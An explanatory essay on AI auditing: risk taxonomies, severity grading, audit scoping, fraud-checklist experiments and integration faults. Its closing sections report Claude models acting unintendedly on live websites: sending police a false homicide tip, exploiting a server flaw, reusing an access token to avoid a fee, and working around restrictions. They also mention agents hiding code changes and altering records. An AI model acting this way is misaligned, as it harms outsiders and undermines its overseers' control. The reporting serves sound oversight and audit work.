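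The worked example, the email-address test of GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4 model released in March 2023, follows the disclosure mechanism. The figures come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark from the same year. They help show how the method works, but don't measure how well current models protect personal data.

The number of example disclosures in the prompt varied by test, and Eticas converted each rate to a severity from 0 to 5.

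| Examples in the prompt | Disclosure rate | Severity | Eticas's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | No or trivial concern |
| One | 51% | 4 | Fails most of the time |
| Three | 84% | 5 | Offers effectively no protection |

The subcategory's grade is based on the highest severity, so a 5 becomes an E. Eticas also labels the problem "systemic" because at least two of the three tests had a severity of 3 or more. The privacy category receives an E too, but only because no other subcategory was assessed. A full audit would test the others before grading the category.

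Eticas reports the peak because the mean, here 45%, would hide how easily the model's protection failed. The mean also depends on how many easy tests the auditor includes. Adding three tests with a rate of 0% would halve the mean to 22.5% without making the model any safer. For the same reason, Eticas grades each type of personal data separately, so that good protection of phone numbers does not hide poor protection of email addresses.

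However, using the peak can penalise systems that auditors test more thoroughly. Suppose a model's true disclosure rate is 55% in each of three tests, the auditor runs each test 20 times, and the top severity begins at 60%. A single test has about a 41% chance of reaching that level by luck, but the chance that at least one of the three does is about 80%. Larger samples would reduce this problem. Labels such as "systemic" and "isolated" also help by showing whether a bad grade rests on one result or several, but the most useful report would include all the rates.

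### How far to trust the Eticas example

Galdon Clavell and colleagues disclose that they work for the company that sells these audits. They call the taxonomy "a tested instrument", but they showed only that their process can turn results from one public benchmark into grades in two of the ten categories. They did not show that a second auditor would reach the same grades, or that systems with worse grades do more harm.

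Galdon Clavell and colleagues sensibly warn that their taxonomy is most developed for the sectors they have seen most often, but they do not report how many of the fifty audited systems had each risk. They also say that weak governance is the main cause of failure in real incidents, but give no figures that would let readers check this. An outside auditor can therefore use the taxonomy to name a risk, but not to estimate how likely it is.

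Legal mappings need similar care. Eticas links its privacy risk to seven outside frameworks, which could save an auditor from searching each one. But the link to the AI Act matches only a provision on confidentiality attacks. An E on this test would give a lawyer reason to examine that provision, but it would not prove a violation. Eticas is careful about this in its entry on unequal outcomes, where it claims no exact matches because a harm is a different kind of thing from a duty to carry out an assessment.

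### Private and shared records

Eticas publishes its established categories and subcategories for anyone to reuse, but keeps most of its mechanisms, tests and thresholds private. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that one complete example is enough to show the method is real, and that publishing more would expose the company's accumulated expertise without strengthening the argument. They also hold back emerging entries to avoid publishing them too early.

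The commercial reason for secrecy is understandable, since competitors could copy years of work. But one example isn't enough to show that the other thresholds are sensible. Secrecy can also stop companies from preparing for an audit, but this mainly justifies keeping the test cases private. A company that knew the 60% threshold could aim for 59%, but it would still have to reduce its disclosure rate to get there.

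The strongest reason to share records is that individual auditors see too few systems. Fifty systems across twelve sectors averages about four per sector. If an auditor tests four lending models and finds none with a particular fault, the true share of lending models with that fault could still be as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If ten auditors each tested four different models and found none, the limit for their combined results would fall to 7%, provided the models were a fair sample and the auditors had all tested for the same fault.

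Common names for risks help auditors combine their results, but are not enough. If one auditor calls a 40% disclosure rate severe and another calls it moderate, their grades cannot be combined even if both use Eticas's identifier for the risk. They would also need to share the rates, the number of trials and a description of the test.

Outsiders also need access to check what companies say about themselves. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that when developers keep incident reports private, nobody else can analyse the causes or hold the developers to account. Mengesha and colleagues credit systematic incident monitoring with improving safety in aviation and medicine.

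Auditors could share much of this information without naming clients or releasing their test cases. Public auditors can go further because they have no method to sell. The Netherlands Court of Audit published its framework and its results for nine named algorithms, including the three that passed. Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues report that other Dutch audit organisations, which had struggled with a lack of methods, saw the framework as a valuable starting point. They have invited auditors in other countries to use it and share their experiences.

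## Choosing which risks to investigate in a given system

A good knowledge base lists far more risks than an auditor has time to test. The risks an auditor chooses to test therefore largely determine what the audit can find, but auditors have few settled procedures for choosing them.

### How auditors turn frameworks into questions

For his 2023 thesis, Sewandono interviewed three auditors at one of the Big Four accountancy firms in the Netherlands. They had two to five years of relevant experience, and each had worked on roughly three audits of AI systems. They first worked with the client to identify the regulations that applied and the risks typical of the client's sector. They then collected questions from several published frameworks, adapted them to the case and asked the client for evidence on each.

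Two of the three auditors said that scoping gave them little trouble, but both found it hard to judge which questions were relevant. An auditor and a client can quickly agree to examine fairness, for example, and still have dozens of fairness questions to choose from. The third auditor described the process as unstructured and said the team sometimes collected the questions first and found headings for them afterwards. This auditor also said that relevance depends on the system's stage of development, since a question about monitoring complaints makes little sense before anyone uses the system.

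Three colleagues at one firm can't show how auditors in general work. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. Some had the same difficulty. A participant from a government agency described piecing together tools from different sources, and said "you need to have expertise to know what to look for". Others found the available checklists too vague or too focused on fairness. The paper also catalogues 390 audit tools. Nearly half help auditors set standards, while only about one in nine help them discover which harms to look for.

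The Dutch firm's problem therefore seems fairly common, but the interviews were mainly about tools, and Ojewale and colleagues found most participants through their own professional networks. More recent interview studies are smaller. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, consulted six experts about a new assurance method after trying it on two real systems. *Auditing Artificial Intelligence in Practice* (2025) reports on a focus group of six senior internal audit managers in Malaysia, and notes that research on how internal auditors deal with AI risks is still limited.

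Some auditors cover the whole list of risks instead of choosing from it. *Impact Matters!* (2026) covers 68 topics and 218 questions in four core interviews, two with an organisational lead and two with a technical lead. Kim and colleagues grade every stage of a system's life, from the case for building it to its monitoring, and give each topic equal weight. Covering the whole list makes it harder to leave out an awkward subject, but the 218 questions average about 55 per interview, which leaves little time to check the answers.

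### A method from sustainability reporting

Companies that write sustainability reports also face a long list of topics, from carbon emissions to working conditions. They use a materiality assessment to decide which topics matter enough to report. Sewandono thought that auditors could scope an AI audit in much the same way, because in both cases people disagree about what matters and no standard method settles the question. He adapted a published six-step version:

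1. Study the client and the system, including its purpose and the people it affects.
2. Choose a perspective, such as that of the business, society or the environment.
3. Identify people who can speak for that perspective.
4. Ask them how important each topic is.
5. Select the most important topics and take the matching questions from a general framework.

The first step comes from ordinary auditing. Sewandono dropped the original step of listing topics because he always used the seven headings of his general framework. He also moved planning for the next assessment to the end of the audit.

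Companies assess materiality for their own sustainability reports, which makes it easy to report strengths and leave out weaknesses. Sewandono's biggest change is to give all the scoping steps to the auditor, partly because a client could engage in "ethics-washing" by limiting the audit to what it already does well.

### The trial on Public Eye

Sewandono tried the method on Public Eye, a system that counts people in camera images at four places in Amsterdam. The city used to have someone watch the live footage. Public Eye deletes the images after sending its counts to the city's crowd managers, who use them to prevent overcrowding.

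He chose the perspective of the people on camera, partly because they were easy to reach. He spent an afternoon at one of the four sites, the Marineterrein, where 20 people agreed to take part. Fifteen were occasional visitors and five came often. Each ranked seven topics, shown on cards, by how much an independent check of that topic would increase their trust in the algorithm. On average, they ranked privacy, transparency and fairness highest.

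Sewandono limited the audit to these three topics because he thought two would be too shallow and four too broad for the time available. By his counts, this reduced the general framework from 245 questions to 76. The trial ended at this stage, before he asked the city for evidence, because the city would cooperate only under a contract and with approval over the findings.

The sample shows that an auditor can carry out the procedure and that some visitors care about privacy, but it is too small to settle close rankings. If 20 people ordered seven cards at random, the average ranks of two given topics would differ by more than 1.3 places about one time in 20. A smaller gap between third and fourth place would therefore be a weak reason to include one topic and drop the other. With five people, the corresponding gap is 2.7 places. The frequent visitors ranked technical robustness third and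 the occasional visitors ranked it fifth, but this difference could easily be chance.

Interviewing more passers-by in the same way would still under-represent people working in the area, most of whom declined to take part. Five of the 20 participants also gave rankings that conflicted with their answers to an earlier open question. Removing those five made little difference to the overall order, but the conflicts suggest that some participants had not understood the topics or had no firm views on them. Accountability, one of the two lowest-ranked topics, needed explaining more often than the others. Sewandono recommends focus groups instead, so that the auditor can explain the topics and ask about conflicting answers.

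The rankings also measured concern, which can differ from risk. Sewandono notes that fairness ranked high even though the system's design made the risk of bias minimal. He did not test this claim, and a counter could miss some people more often than others. But the system reports only a total, so it is hard to see how being missed would disadvantage a particular person.

Technical robustness is a more serious omission. Public Eye's reported accuracy is about 90%, but if it undercounts dense crowds, crowd managers could react too late. A crowd manager would probably think of this risk, but a visitor has little reason to. Choosing the visitor's perspective may therefore have affected the scope more than the small sample did.

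### The auditor's choice at SmartLoan

In the fictional SmartLoan case, the auditor, Compact, chooses risks without a survey. It selects fairness because the system affects people's access to credit, reliability because errors affect borrowers and the company's profits, and security because the system handles sensitive data and may attract fraud. Each reason links a feature of the system to a possible harm, which the Public Eye rankings did not do.

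The three criteria chosen for SmartLoan leave out transparency. This is surprising, because the article opens with the example of being refused a loan without knowing why, and says that explainability may be more important for systems that affect people's lives or rights. If SmartLoan's counterfactual messages to applicants were misleading, an audit of these three criteria could miss the problem. The criteria are only an example, but an auditor who used them for a real lender would need to justify leaving out transparency.

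The purpose of the audit limits this freedom. Compact advises auditors to decide first whether they are assessing trustworthiness in general or conformity with the AI Act. An auditor checking conformity can't drop transparency or human oversight, because the Act requires both.

Tailoring criteria to each system also makes audits harder to compare. One auditor could pass SmartLoan on fairness, reliability and security, and another could fail it on transparency, even if they agree on all the facts. To address this, Compact recommends starting from recognised frameworks, involving people from several disciplines and explaining how the auditor selected the criteria. The explanation is probably the most useful of these to readers, because it helps them see what the audit did not examine.

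### Scoping an audit of a benefits chatbot

Suppose a city offers residents a chatbot that answers questions about welfare benefits. It runs on a supplier's language model and cannot decide claims or change records. The auditor has 15 working days, a test account, the benefit rules and the city's conversation logs, but no access to the supplier's systems.

The auditor draws up six candidate risks from a knowledge base, the city's complaints and a conversation with a local advice centre, then rates each from 1 to 5 for likelihood, severity and testability. Likelihood is how probable it is that the chatbot has the problem to a degree that matters. Severity is how much the problem would harm a person it affected. Testability is how well the auditor could find out whether the chatbot has the problem to that degree, given the time and access available. Priority is likelihood multiplied by severity.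 All the ratings are invented.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Priority | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells people who qualify for a benefit that they do not | 4 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Gives worse advice to people writing in a second language | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Gives people who need a member of staff no way to reach one | 3 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Shows one resident's details to another | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
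| Gives answers that people mistake for official decisions | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Gives false advice after a user manipulates it | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Each rating needs a reason. Wrong advice gets a 4 for likelihood partly because Metaxa's group found that chatbots often gave inaccurate answers about US abortion law, which, like benefit rules, varies from place to place. It gets a 5 for severity because someone wrongly told they don't qualify may go without income for months. Manipulation gets a 2 for severity because users who trick this chatbot mostly mislead themselves. An auditor with results from many similar chatbots could replace the likelihood ratings with prior probabilities.

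The auditor chooses the first three risks and divides the 15 days as follows:

- **Wrong advice (six days):** Write 300 questions about people who qualify under the rules, have a benefits officer check the expected answers, and count how often the chatbot says they don't. The criterion is no more than 2%.
- **Second-language users (five days):** Ask residents who speak the language less fluently to reword 100 of the questions, then compare the error rates for the two versions.
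- **Access to staff (two days):** Trace 40 logged requests for a member of staff and check how many people got a reply within two working days.
- **Checks outside the three risks (two days):** Spend one day on the supplier's own tests for data leaks and the other reading 60 randomly chosen conversations.

Reading some conversations at random is a modest safeguard against choosing the wrong risks. If a problem affects 5% of conversations, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example, although the auditor still has to recognise it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a similar approach for checking whether researchers understand AI-produced work. Under its proposal, auditors work within a fixed budget and choose most of what they examine, but select a portion at random.

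The report should also list what the auditor left out. The checklist in *Audit Cards* (2025) asks for exclusions, limits on resources and the changes that would make an evaluation obsolete. For the chatbot, the statement might read:

- **Data leaks:** not assessed beyond the supplier's documents, because the auditor had no access to its systems.
- **Answers mistaken for decisions:** not tested, because the auditor gave priority to three other risks.
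- **Manipulation:** not tested, because the chatbot cannot change records. This reason will no longer hold if the city connects it to claimants' files.

### How a different rating changes the scope

The auditor gave mistaken decisions a 3 for severity, assuming that most people would still apply after a discouraging answer. Suppose the advice centre reports that its clients usually give up after reading a "no" on a city website. The auditor would then raise the severity to 5, which would raise the priority from 9 to 15 and displace access to staff (priority 12). To investigate mistaken decisions, the auditor would show the chatbot's answers to a group of residents and ask what they thought the city had decided.

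Changing one rating has replaced one of the three risks in scope, even though the chatbot itself hasn't changed. When two risks have similar scores, the auditor should therefore try a few plausible ratings and check whether the ranking changes. Wrong advice stays in the top three even if its likelihood falls from 4 to 3, so the case for including it is much stronger.

It is safer to rank risks by likelihood and harm first, then use testability to decide whether to test a risk, ask for more access or report it as not assessed. If auditors multiplied all three ratings in this example, the same three risks would remain at the top, but data leaks would fall from fourth place to last, with a score of 20 out of a possible 125. They would fall only because the auditor has less access, so a company could push a risk down the list by withholding information.

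Multiplying likelihood by severity has its own weakness, because the ratings are rough labels, not measurements. A data leak scores 10, but so would a trivial fault that was almost certain to occur (5 × 2). Many people would consider the leak worse, so the auditor spends a day on it despite its place in the table.

The scope can also change once testing begins. Davis and colleagues distinguish exploring possible risks from determining whether those risks are present, how common they are and how severe. An auditor could spend the first two days testing briefly for all six risks before deciding how to spend the other 13. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. That freedom is valuable, but the report should record each change, since an auditor could otherwise hide an unwelcome result by dropping the test.

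### Who should set the scope

The client knows things the auditor needs to know, such as who uses the system, what has gone wrong and which changes are coming, but it may also have reasons to steer the auditor away from a problem. Sewandono's interviewees said that clients sought AI audits largely to manage their reputation and reassure stakeholders. One client had already had bad press in the United States and wanted to prevent similar incidents in Europe. A client that mainly wants to reassure stakeholders has little incentive to pay for a thorough search of its weakest area.

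The auditors interviewed said they mostly chose the questions themselves. One explained that when clients considered a point less relevant, the team usually kept it in the report as a lower priority. This is somewhat reassuring, but the auditors were describing their own independence.

A client can narrow an audit without removing a risk from it. Suppose the benefits chatbot gives wrong advice to 2% of fluent writers and 15% of second-language writers, who make up a fifth of its users. The overall error rate is 4.6%. If the city asks the auditor to use only the questions on its website, all in fluent language, the auditor will find an error rate of about 2% and the chatbot will meet the criterion. The report would still appear to cover wrong advice. The city could get a similar result by paying for six days instead of 15, since the auditor would probably drop the second-language test.

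Companies can also choose which auditors to admit. A civil society auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that access usually goes to people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and mandatory disclosure of financial ties. Owotogbe and colleagues want each report to state who selected and funded the auditor, and whether the auditor had helped to build or run the system. Disclosure helps readers judge the result, but it doesn't make up for tests that weren't run.

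Regulators can require some tests regardless of what the client prefers. New York's Local Law 144 does this for hiring tools, but at minimum it requires only a comparison of selection rates across groups. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audit criteria that draw on both the law and the auditors' own experience, because a purely mathematical view of bias is insufficient. Cen and Alur point out that the law's rules also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An employer could therefore meet the requirement even if recruiters used the tool's scores unfairly, so a legal minimum works better as a starting point for an audit than as its full scope.

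Auditors often leave out the people a system affects, who may know about harms that nobody else has considered. The interviews in *Impact Matters!* include affected people only if necessary and relevant. In one of their trials, Kim and colleagues interviewed seven people who designed, built, ran or used a tool for allocating housing assistance, but nobody from the communities it affected, even though their framework has a role for such people. Many of Ojewale and colleagues' participants wanted to involve affected people but didn't necessarily have the tools to do so, and some worried about token consultation.

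Asking people to describe particular harms is probably more useful than asking them to rank risk categories. In *WeAudit* (2025), a study in which users reported harmful outputs from generative AI, 31 of 45 users said the structured report form helped them express their thoughts and understand the harms. Three of the practitioners who read the reports wanted users to rate severity too, to help practitioners set priorities. The researchers and the people who checked the reports still found dozens of them hard to interpret, so an auditor would have to follow up on some.

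For the benefits chatbot, the auditor should make the final choice of which risks to investigate, starting from whatever the law requires. Claimants and advice workers are well placed to suggest risks and rate their severity, while the auditor is better placed to judge how likely each risk is and whether it can be tested. The city should be able to correct facts and object to a test, but not veto it. If the city refuses the access or money a test needs, the report should name the test and give the city's reason.

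## Whether a list of expected risks helps auditors or narrows their view

The auditor of the benefits chatbot started with six risks drawn from a knowledge base, the city's complaints and a local advice centre. The auditor's best chance of finding a problem that none of these sources mentioned was to notice it in the 60 randomly chosen conversations. A list helps auditors remember what to check, but an auditor who has worked through every item may conclude that nothing is left to find.

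### What auditors gain from a list

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) catalogues risks from general-purpose AI, partly to serve as a checklist. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that safety engineers assume people are fallible, and that going through a checklist makes people much less likely to overlook a risk. They describe checklists as one tool among several, alongside experienced specialists who can relate a new situation to past incidents. They also warn that their catalogue is not exhaustive and call it a starting point for finding more risks.

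A list that aids memory is especially valuable in a young field. The three auditors Sewandono interviewed had each worked on roughly three audits of AI systems, so they could remember only a few ways such systems fail. A good list would also let them check for failures that others had found in systems the three had never seen.

Lists also make results comparable. The Netherlands Court of Audit put the same questions to all nine organisations, so it could report that all six failing algorithms had weak access control. Nine auditors who each chose their own questions might have written good reports without anyone noticing this pattern.

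### Experiments on fraud checklists

Accounting researchers have tested whether lists of expected risks improve auditors' judgement. Most of their experiments concern "red flags", which are warning signs that a company's managers may be committing fraud.

In 1989, Karen Pincus published an experiment with 137 auditors, some of whom used a red-flags questionnaire. The cases included a company with fraud and one without. Auditors with the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform set of warning signs. But they did no better on the company without fraud, and they judged the fraudulent company less accurately than auditors who had no questionnaire.

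Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a real fraud case from the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some auditors received a standard checklist based on the risk categories in the US auditing standard on fraud, and others did not. Separately, some received a standard audit programme (a ready-made set of procedures), while others had to design their own. The researchers compared everyone's procedures with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

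Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme planned less effective procedures for finding the fraud and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. Auditors who rated the risk higher were more willing to consult a specialist but did not plan better procedures. Recognising a risk and knowing how to test for it therefore seem to be separate skills, which is a good reason to attach a test to each risk in a knowledge base.

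Asare and Wright's result on the checklist is limited because the company in their study had committed fraud. Any tool that made auditors less suspicious would have looked harmful in that case, but helpful if the company had been honest. Pincus's experiment also included an honest company. The questionnaire did not improve judgements of that company, so nothing offset the loss of accuracy on the fraudulent one.

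One possible explanation is dilution, in which irrelevant information weakens the effect of relevant evidence. In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood asked senior auditors to assess the risk of fraud. When they received irrelevant information, those using a decision aid lowered their assessments more than those without one.

The same thing could happen at SmartLoan. Suppose complaints lead the auditor to think there is a 50% chance that the software treats women unfairly. Learning that SmartLoan encrypts its backups should leave the figure at 50%, because encryption has nothing to do with fairness. But a long checklist produces dozens of reassuring answers like this, and the auditor may let them soften the overall judgement. Eticas grades a system by its worst result, which is a sensible protection against this, at least once the auditor has test results.

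*Fraudulent financial reporting* describes a questionnaire sent to 100 external auditors in Egypt, which found that they considered red flags helpful for detecting fraud. This is weak evidence that the lists work, since the survey measured opinions and not performance. A release from North Carolina State University, *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud*, reports that the warning signs auditors use most are less effective at identifying fraud than some they use less. A list based on common practice could therefore direct attention to the weaker signs.

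### What experienced auditors know about error rates

Experienced auditors are an imperfect alternative to lists because their knowledge also has gaps. In 1991, Alison Ashton compared records of actual errors in company accounts with auditors' beliefs about how often such errors occur. She found that the auditors' knowledge was limited and that differences in experience did little to explain who knew more.

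A 1990 study by Robert Libby and David Frederick found more benefit from experience. When shown an unusual audit result, more experienced auditors suggested more plausible errors that could have caused it, and tended to suggest errors that are common in practice. The two studies are compatible if experience teaches auditors which errors are typical but not their actual rates. Experienced auditors would then be good at suggesting what might be wrong, but a written record of how often each error occurred would be a better source of prior probabilities.

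### Applying the results to AI audits

These fraud experiments apply only partly to AI audits. A manager who commits fraud tries to hide it and may know which warning signs auditors look for. Nobody was hiding OXREC's swapped formulas, and an auditor whose checklist included calculating a few scores by hand would probably have found them. The experiments are more relevant when someone has a reason to conceal a problem, as when a company gives auditors fairer answers than it gives its users.

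The participants also judged risks and planned procedures for a written case, whereas an AI auditor can often measure the problem directly. An impact ratio of 0.75, for example, does not change with the number of other items the system passes. A list is therefore more likely to distort which tests an AI auditor chooses than how the auditor reads a clear result. The risk of distortion is greater in audits that consist mostly of documents and interviews, because these depend more on the auditor's overall impression.

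Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with flawed image models offers some evidence from AI. The only explanation method that led people to reject a flawed model depended on someone naming the right concept first. A list can supply that concept, but only for a flaw someone has already thought of.

Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of auditors the same system with planted faults, some on the list and some not, and showing the list to only one group. Suppose there are five faults of each kind. Auditors with the list might find all five listed faults and one of the others, while auditors without it might find three of each. Both groups would have found six, so researchers who counted only the total would conclude that the list made no difference, even though it changed which faults the auditors found.

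Davis and colleagues note that the 58 documents in their review contain limited empirical evidence. They recommend studying how practitioners adopt, use and resist audit methods in their daily work. Such research could show what auditors do with a list when they are short of time, which a controlled experiment might not.

### Faults between components

Existing AI lists are particularly weak on faults that arise where the parts of a system meet. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 800 measures that computing researchers use to assess the ethical and social effects of AI. According to Davis and colleagues, 57.3% of these measures target the model and only 3% the full system, which would be about 24 measures. Davis and one co-author worked on both papers, so one paper does not independently confirm the other. The percentages describe the measures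 available, not how often auditors use each one.

Rismani and colleagues also found that researchers usually consider only a narrow set of hazards for each type of harm. An auditor can therefore have the right heading on a list and still miss the problem. "Performance" is broad enough to cover a fault anywhere in SmartLoan's product, but an auditor who tests only the model's accuracy will miss a fault in how the software passes data to the model. Davis and colleagues criticise a 2025 audit by DeGrave and colleagues for claiming to examine systems that classify skin cancers but measuring only how well the models performed.

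Davis and colleagues take four common integration faults from a case study of aerospace development. SmartLoan could have a version of each, as in these invented examples.

| Fault | Example at SmartLoan |
|---|---|
| Poor sequencing | The software switches to a new approval threshold an hour before it switches to the new model, so it judges old scores by the new threshold |
| Inadequate safety margins | Managers remove the manual review of borderline cases without making the automatic threshold more cautious |
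| Missing warnings | The service that reads bank statements fails and reports an income of zero, and nobody receives an alert |
| Unexpected outputs from unfamiliar inputs | A new type of bank statement lists refunds as income, so the software approves people who cannot repay |

A model audit could miss all four, because the model would calculate correctly from its inputs. OXREC had a similar fault. Each formula was sound, but the software applied it to the wrong group.

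Other faults arise between companies. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. An auditor could have tested the model's accuracy, fairness and security thoroughly without asking what would happen if the supplier withdrew it.

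Aerospace regulators require audits of how components work together, and auditors must test the whole system for system-level faults. These requirements have not prevented every such failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues cite accounts that attribute the crashes to control software that Boeing had updated without adequate review, and to pilots' lack of training in dealing with its errors. Listing integration as a risk makes a check more likely, but somebody still has to do the check properly after each change.

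### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases in which the company's models took unintended actions on real websites.

Anthropic asked a Claude model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page described an unsolved killing and included a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe the perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

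The harm was small because the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, but an investigator who took it seriously could have wasted time on it. The incident is a useful test of the six common categories because it does not fit easily into any of them.

| Category | Typical question | Would it have prompted a check? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Does the model complete its task? | Probably not, since filling in the form completed the task |
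| Fairness | Does it treat groups differently? | No |
| Privacy | Does it expose personal data? | No |
| Security | Can an attacker get into the system? | No, since nobody attacked it |
| Governance | Who approved live internet access, and who reviews what the model does? | Possibly |
| Transparency | Do people know they are dealing with AI? | Possibly, if the auditor thought of people outside the test |

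Governance is the most promising category, but an auditor could ask who approved the access, receive a name and move on. It would be more useful to ask what the model could do to people outside the company while carrying out its task.

More recent lists would have helped somewhat. Eticas has a category for AI agents, and Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue has a section on agency that includes deception. But an auditor who read "deception" might have tested whether the model lies to achieve a goal. That would have been the wrong test if, as Anthropic thinks, the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

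The model's instructions were a list of expected risks. Bot Mutiny reports that they banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid the model to send a form. The list therefore did not cover a false tip, unless a false tip counts as destructive. Anthropic could instead have allowed the model to read pages and fill in forms but not to send anything. A list of permitted actions also blocks harms that nobody predicted, although it may block harmless actions. An auditor can check which kind of list a system uses without having to predict every harm.

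Security would have been a better guide to some of the other cases. Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw to run commands on a university's server when it could not reach a tool it needed. Claude Mythos 5 used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. Security auditors know these techniques well, but they usually ask how to protect the client's system from outsiders, rather than how to protect outsiders from the system, as these cases required.

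An audit limited to the products Anthropic sells would have excluded all these cases, even if the auditor had a perfect list of risks, because they happened during Anthropic's evaluations and internal use.

### When findings shape the next search

A knowledge base can also make an untested risk look rare, because auditors find and record the problems they test for, then use that record to decide what to test next.

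Suppose one in four lending systems charges some groups higher interest, and one in four has an application form that blind people cannot complete. In the first year, auditors examine 100 systems and have time to test each for only one fault. Assume the tests are always accurate. The auditors test 80 systems for unequal interest and find 20 cases, then test the other 20 for inaccessible forms and find five.

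The record now shows unequal interest in 20 of 100 audits and inaccessible forms in only five. The auditors decide that forms are a minor issue and stop testing them. After another four years with 100 audits each, the record looks like this:

| Fault | Times tested | Times found | Share of all 500 audits | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal interest | 480 | 120 | 24% | 25% |
| Inaccessible form | 20 | 5 | 1% | 25% |

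Unequal interest and inaccessible forms occur at the same rate, but an auditor who looks at the share of all audits would conclude that unequal interest is 24 times as common. The auditors have missed about 120 inaccessible forms.

Dividing findings by the number of tests corrects the estimate, which is one more reason to record the tests that found nothing. Twenty tests are still very few. If the 20 systems were a random sample, the true rate for forms could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. An auditor should treat this uncertainty as a reason to test more.

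The auditors could also have set aside ten audits a year for the neglected fault. Over the four later years, they would have tested 40 more forms and found about ten more faults, and the plausible range would have narrowed to about 16–37%. They would also have found about ten fewer cases of unequal interest, so the total number of findings in this example would have stayed about the same, but they would have known much more about the neglected fault.

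Real records can mislead in other ways. If auditors test forms only after complaints, the share of tests that find a problem will be higher than the share of lenders that have one. If companies fix unequal interest because auditors always look for it, that problem will become rarer while the forms stay the same. The old record would then lead auditors to concentrate on the problem that companies had already started to solve. A table of test counts also omits any risk that nobody has named.

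### Finding what the list leaves out

An auditor can search for problems before consulting the list. At SmartLoan, the auditor might spend the first day following real applications through the product and writing down anything that could hurt someone, then compare these notes with the knowledge base and add what was missing. This order should reduce the list's influence on what the auditor notices. But the fraud experiments compared auditors who had a list with auditors who did not, so they do not show whether consulting the list later keeps it from narrowing an auditor's view.

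Some structure may make an open search more productive. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a thesis on fraud, found that auditors who were prompted to link warning signs and unusual figures to managers' goals identified more of the ways in which managers were most likely to be committing fraud. An auditor of an AI agent could similarly ask, for each restriction on the agent, how it might finish the task anyway. Anthropic attributes most of the website cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, so this question would probably have led an auditor towards several of them. It would not have led to the false tip, because no restriction was blocking the model.

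Developers can search more widely because they can run many simulated tasks and read what the model does. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. The purpose of these studies is to find concrete failures that developers and evaluators can then measure. An open search can add new entries to the list, although a single case does not show how common a failure is.

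People affected by a system can report problems that auditors would not think of. End users have leading roles in 39.7% of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, mainly where a system interacts with its surroundings. A blind applicant would discover the inaccessible form in minutes. But users are less likely to notice a fault between two suppliers, and sometimes nobody can identify the affected people in advance. Anthropic's test used randomly selected webpages, so no auditor would have known to interview the Philadelphia police.

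Incident monitoring has a similar weakness, because it depends on somebody noticing the incident. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. An auditor searching public incident databases in August would have found no record of it. The company's own logs were a better source, but Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it.

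A log search can also miss incidents if it leaves out relevant logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which models had broken into real systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth in a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which it had missed and noticed only while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and the company found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

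The wider search is fairly good evidence that the company had not missed another serious break-in of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of behaviour, because the search was for incidents as severe as those four. Even if done correctly, such a search could miss a false message in a public form.

Anthropic has since built tools that, in its own tests, blocked all the website cases it described. The tools work on these known examples, but new behaviour might still get past them. The company also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Cutting off access is a stronger safeguard against unexpected actions on websites because it does not depend on recognising them. But it also makes the evaluations less realistic, so the company may learn less about how its models behave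 online.

Auditors should report the risks they did not test as well as those they considered and dropped. Davis and colleagues cite Wilson and colleagues (2021), who examined a single product in their audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics and thought that "understanding what we were not auditing" mattered as much as defining what they were. A knowledge base should mark untested risks as "not tested", because a blank or a zero could lead the next auditor to think they are rare.

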